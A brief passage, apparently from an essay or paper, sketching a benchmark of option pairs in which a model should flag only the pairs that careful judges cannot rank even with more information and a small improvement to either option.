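Such a benchmark would need at least four kinds of pair: some with an obvious winner, some that are equally good, some that extra information would settle, and some that careful judges still can't rank even with that information and a small improvement to either option. A model would pass only if it flagged the fourth kind and none of the others.
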